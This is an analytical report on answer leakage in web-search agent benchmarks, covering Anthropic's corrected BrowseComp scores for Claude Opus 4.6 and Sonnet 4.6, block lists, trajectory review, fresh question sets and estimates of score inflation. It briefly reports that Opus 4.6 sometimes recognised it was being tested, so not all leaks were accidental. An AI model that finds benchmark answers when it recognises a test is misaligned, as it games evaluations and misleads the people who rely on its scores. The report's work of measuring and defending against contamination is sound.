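In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores for two Claude models after an improved detection program flagged more answers that came from leaked material. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 3 such answers for a single agent and 11 for several agents working together, out of 1,266 questions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, lists 9 for a single agent and 11 for several.

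| Model and set-up | Flagged answers | Right again with the leak blocked | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 (0.24%) | Not rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 (0.87%) | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 (0.71%) | Not rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 (0.87%) | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

(The last score fell by seven answers, although only six of the reruns were wrong.)

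For Opus, the rate was 3.7 times as high with several agents as with one. That fits the idea that more searching exposes more answers, but for Sonnet the two rates were close. The single-agent counts include only cases an earlier check had missed, so the total number of leaks was probably higher.

Anthropic links the corrections to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test, so not every leak happened by accident during an ordinary search.

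Before the corrections, using several agents raised the score by 2.8 points for Opus and 7.9 for Sonnet. Anthropic then marked the flagged single-agent answers wrong but reran the flagged multi-agent ones, so the corrected scores for the two set-ups aren't directly comparable. If every flagged answer counts as wrong, the gains are 2.2 and 7.7 points. The flagged leaks account for at most about 0.6 points of the gain for Opus and 0.2 for Sonnet.

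### Block lists and inspection of trajectories

A block list keeps an agent away from sites known to host the answers. It is easy to set up but misses sites nobody has found yet, and Anthropic had to extend its own list before rerunning the flagged questions. Restricting access to the original dataset doesn't solve the problem either, because other people upload copies. Some of the copies Han and colleagues found lacked the marker text that benchmark makers include so that developers can keep the questions out of training data.

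A broad blocklist can also remove legitimate evidence. Pang and colleagues block GitHub repositories and Hugging Face dataset pages, which could make a question about software harder for reasons unrelated to leakage.

Inspecting trajectories can reveal leaks on sites that no list covers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic has Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every trajectory, and people then check the ones it flags. The BrowseComp corrections show that this kind of review can miss cases. Outsiders often can't inspect trajectories, because many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of pages.

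A leaked page in a trajectory doesn't prove that the agent needed it. In one run that Pang and colleagues describe, the agent found the answer in independent sources before it found the benchmark's copy. Rerunning the question with the leak blocked is fairer than marking the answer wrong, because some answers stay right, as 8 of Opus's did.

### New questions and fixed collections

New questions have no leaked answers at first, and models can't have memorised them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. Every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, even though people solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so much of the models' higher score on BrowseComp probably came from what they already knew.

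This protection is temporary because search agents may find LiveBrowseComp on Hugging Face, where the researchers posted it, and later models can learn the facts in training. Replacing the questions regularly would help, but it would make scores from different editions harder to compare.

A fixed document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, keeps out copies of the benchmark's answers posted after it was built, but a model can still answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with no documents, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its training may have included BrowseComp. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some models reproduce complete test questions and answers even before developers train them to act as assistants.

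A specialised collection can also leak answers if it contains the benchmark's source material. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources, answered 100 MedQA questions. They found leaks for at least 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions, which come from medical abstracts that Valyu can search.

Fixed collections also leave out much of what makes the web difficult. Chen and colleagues note that their collection does not fully represent interactive pages, changing layouts, multimedia or PDFs that software cannot read. A saved page never changes, so the test can't show whether a verifier would notice that a price or an office-holder's name is out of date.

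A fixed collection of pages contains unreliable sources only if they were collected with the rest or if someone adds them, as *DRNoise* did with its false pages. BrowseComp-Plus holds evidence for every clue, so a gain from checking could be smaller on the open web than on this benchmark.

### How much of a gain leakage could explain

Leakage raises a score by

ℓ(a₁ − a₀)

where ℓ is the share of questions on which the agent meets leaked material, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions with the leak available, and a₀ is its accuracy on them with the leak blocked. Pang and colleagues measured these for five openly available models used as search agents.

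| Agent | Questions with a leak (ℓ) | Accuracy with the leak (a₁) | Accuracy with it blocked (a₀) | Fall in the overall score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |

The median fall was 0.6 points. The largest was for Agents-A1, which dropped from 63.4% to 58.3%, below the 61.6% scored by the team's own agent, Glasseeker-9B.

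A search agent can find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so there were few wrong answers for the leaks to correct.

Wang and colleagues' headline estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4% is probably too high for the case they describe. It appears to come from comparing Tongyi DeepResearch's score of 24.8% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with its score of 20.8% on the subset for which its searches returned no benchmark-related page. Only 3 of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so leaked answers could have added at most 2 points.

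Leaked answers could have had a larger effect on MedMCQA, where search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent was right on 95% of the questions with leaked answers. Without the leaks, it might have scored between 72% and 84% on those questions. The lower figure is its average without search, and the higher is its accuracy when it found benchmark-related pages that contained neither the question's text nor its answer. On those assumptions, leaks account for about 2.5 to 5.4 of the 14.9 points gained from search.

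Leakage can explain a gain from checking only if it helps the checked run more than the baseline. If a checking loop doubled the share of questions with a leak and changed nothing else, its score would rise by the amount in the table's last column, typically 0.6 points. The verifiers in Marco DeepResearch and LoHoSearch added 3.9 to 8.6 points on BrowseComp, so doubling the median leak rate would explain roughly a tenth of these gains. Doubling the leak rate of Agents-A1 could explain more than half of the largest gain and all of the smallest.

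The lower estimate is more likely for LoHoSearch, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even if checking had tripled that model's exposure to leaked answers, leakage would have accounted for only about 1 point of the 3.9 to 5.8 point gain. However, the two teams ran the model in different systems.

Large gains also occur when leakage from the live web plays little or no part. FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 11.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection. With Pang and colleagues' safeguards in place, restarting runs that had used up their budget raised Glasseeker-9B's BrowseComp score from 54.5% to 61.6%.

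Gains of 1 or 2 points are much less secure, because ordinary leakage could produce most of them. None of these studies measured leakage on GAIA, the benchmark where DeepVerifier had its clearest gain. GAIA's public questions have been online since 2023. Researchers could determine how much leakage affects their own results by applying the same filters to the baseline run and the checked run, then reporting how many leaks still got through in each.
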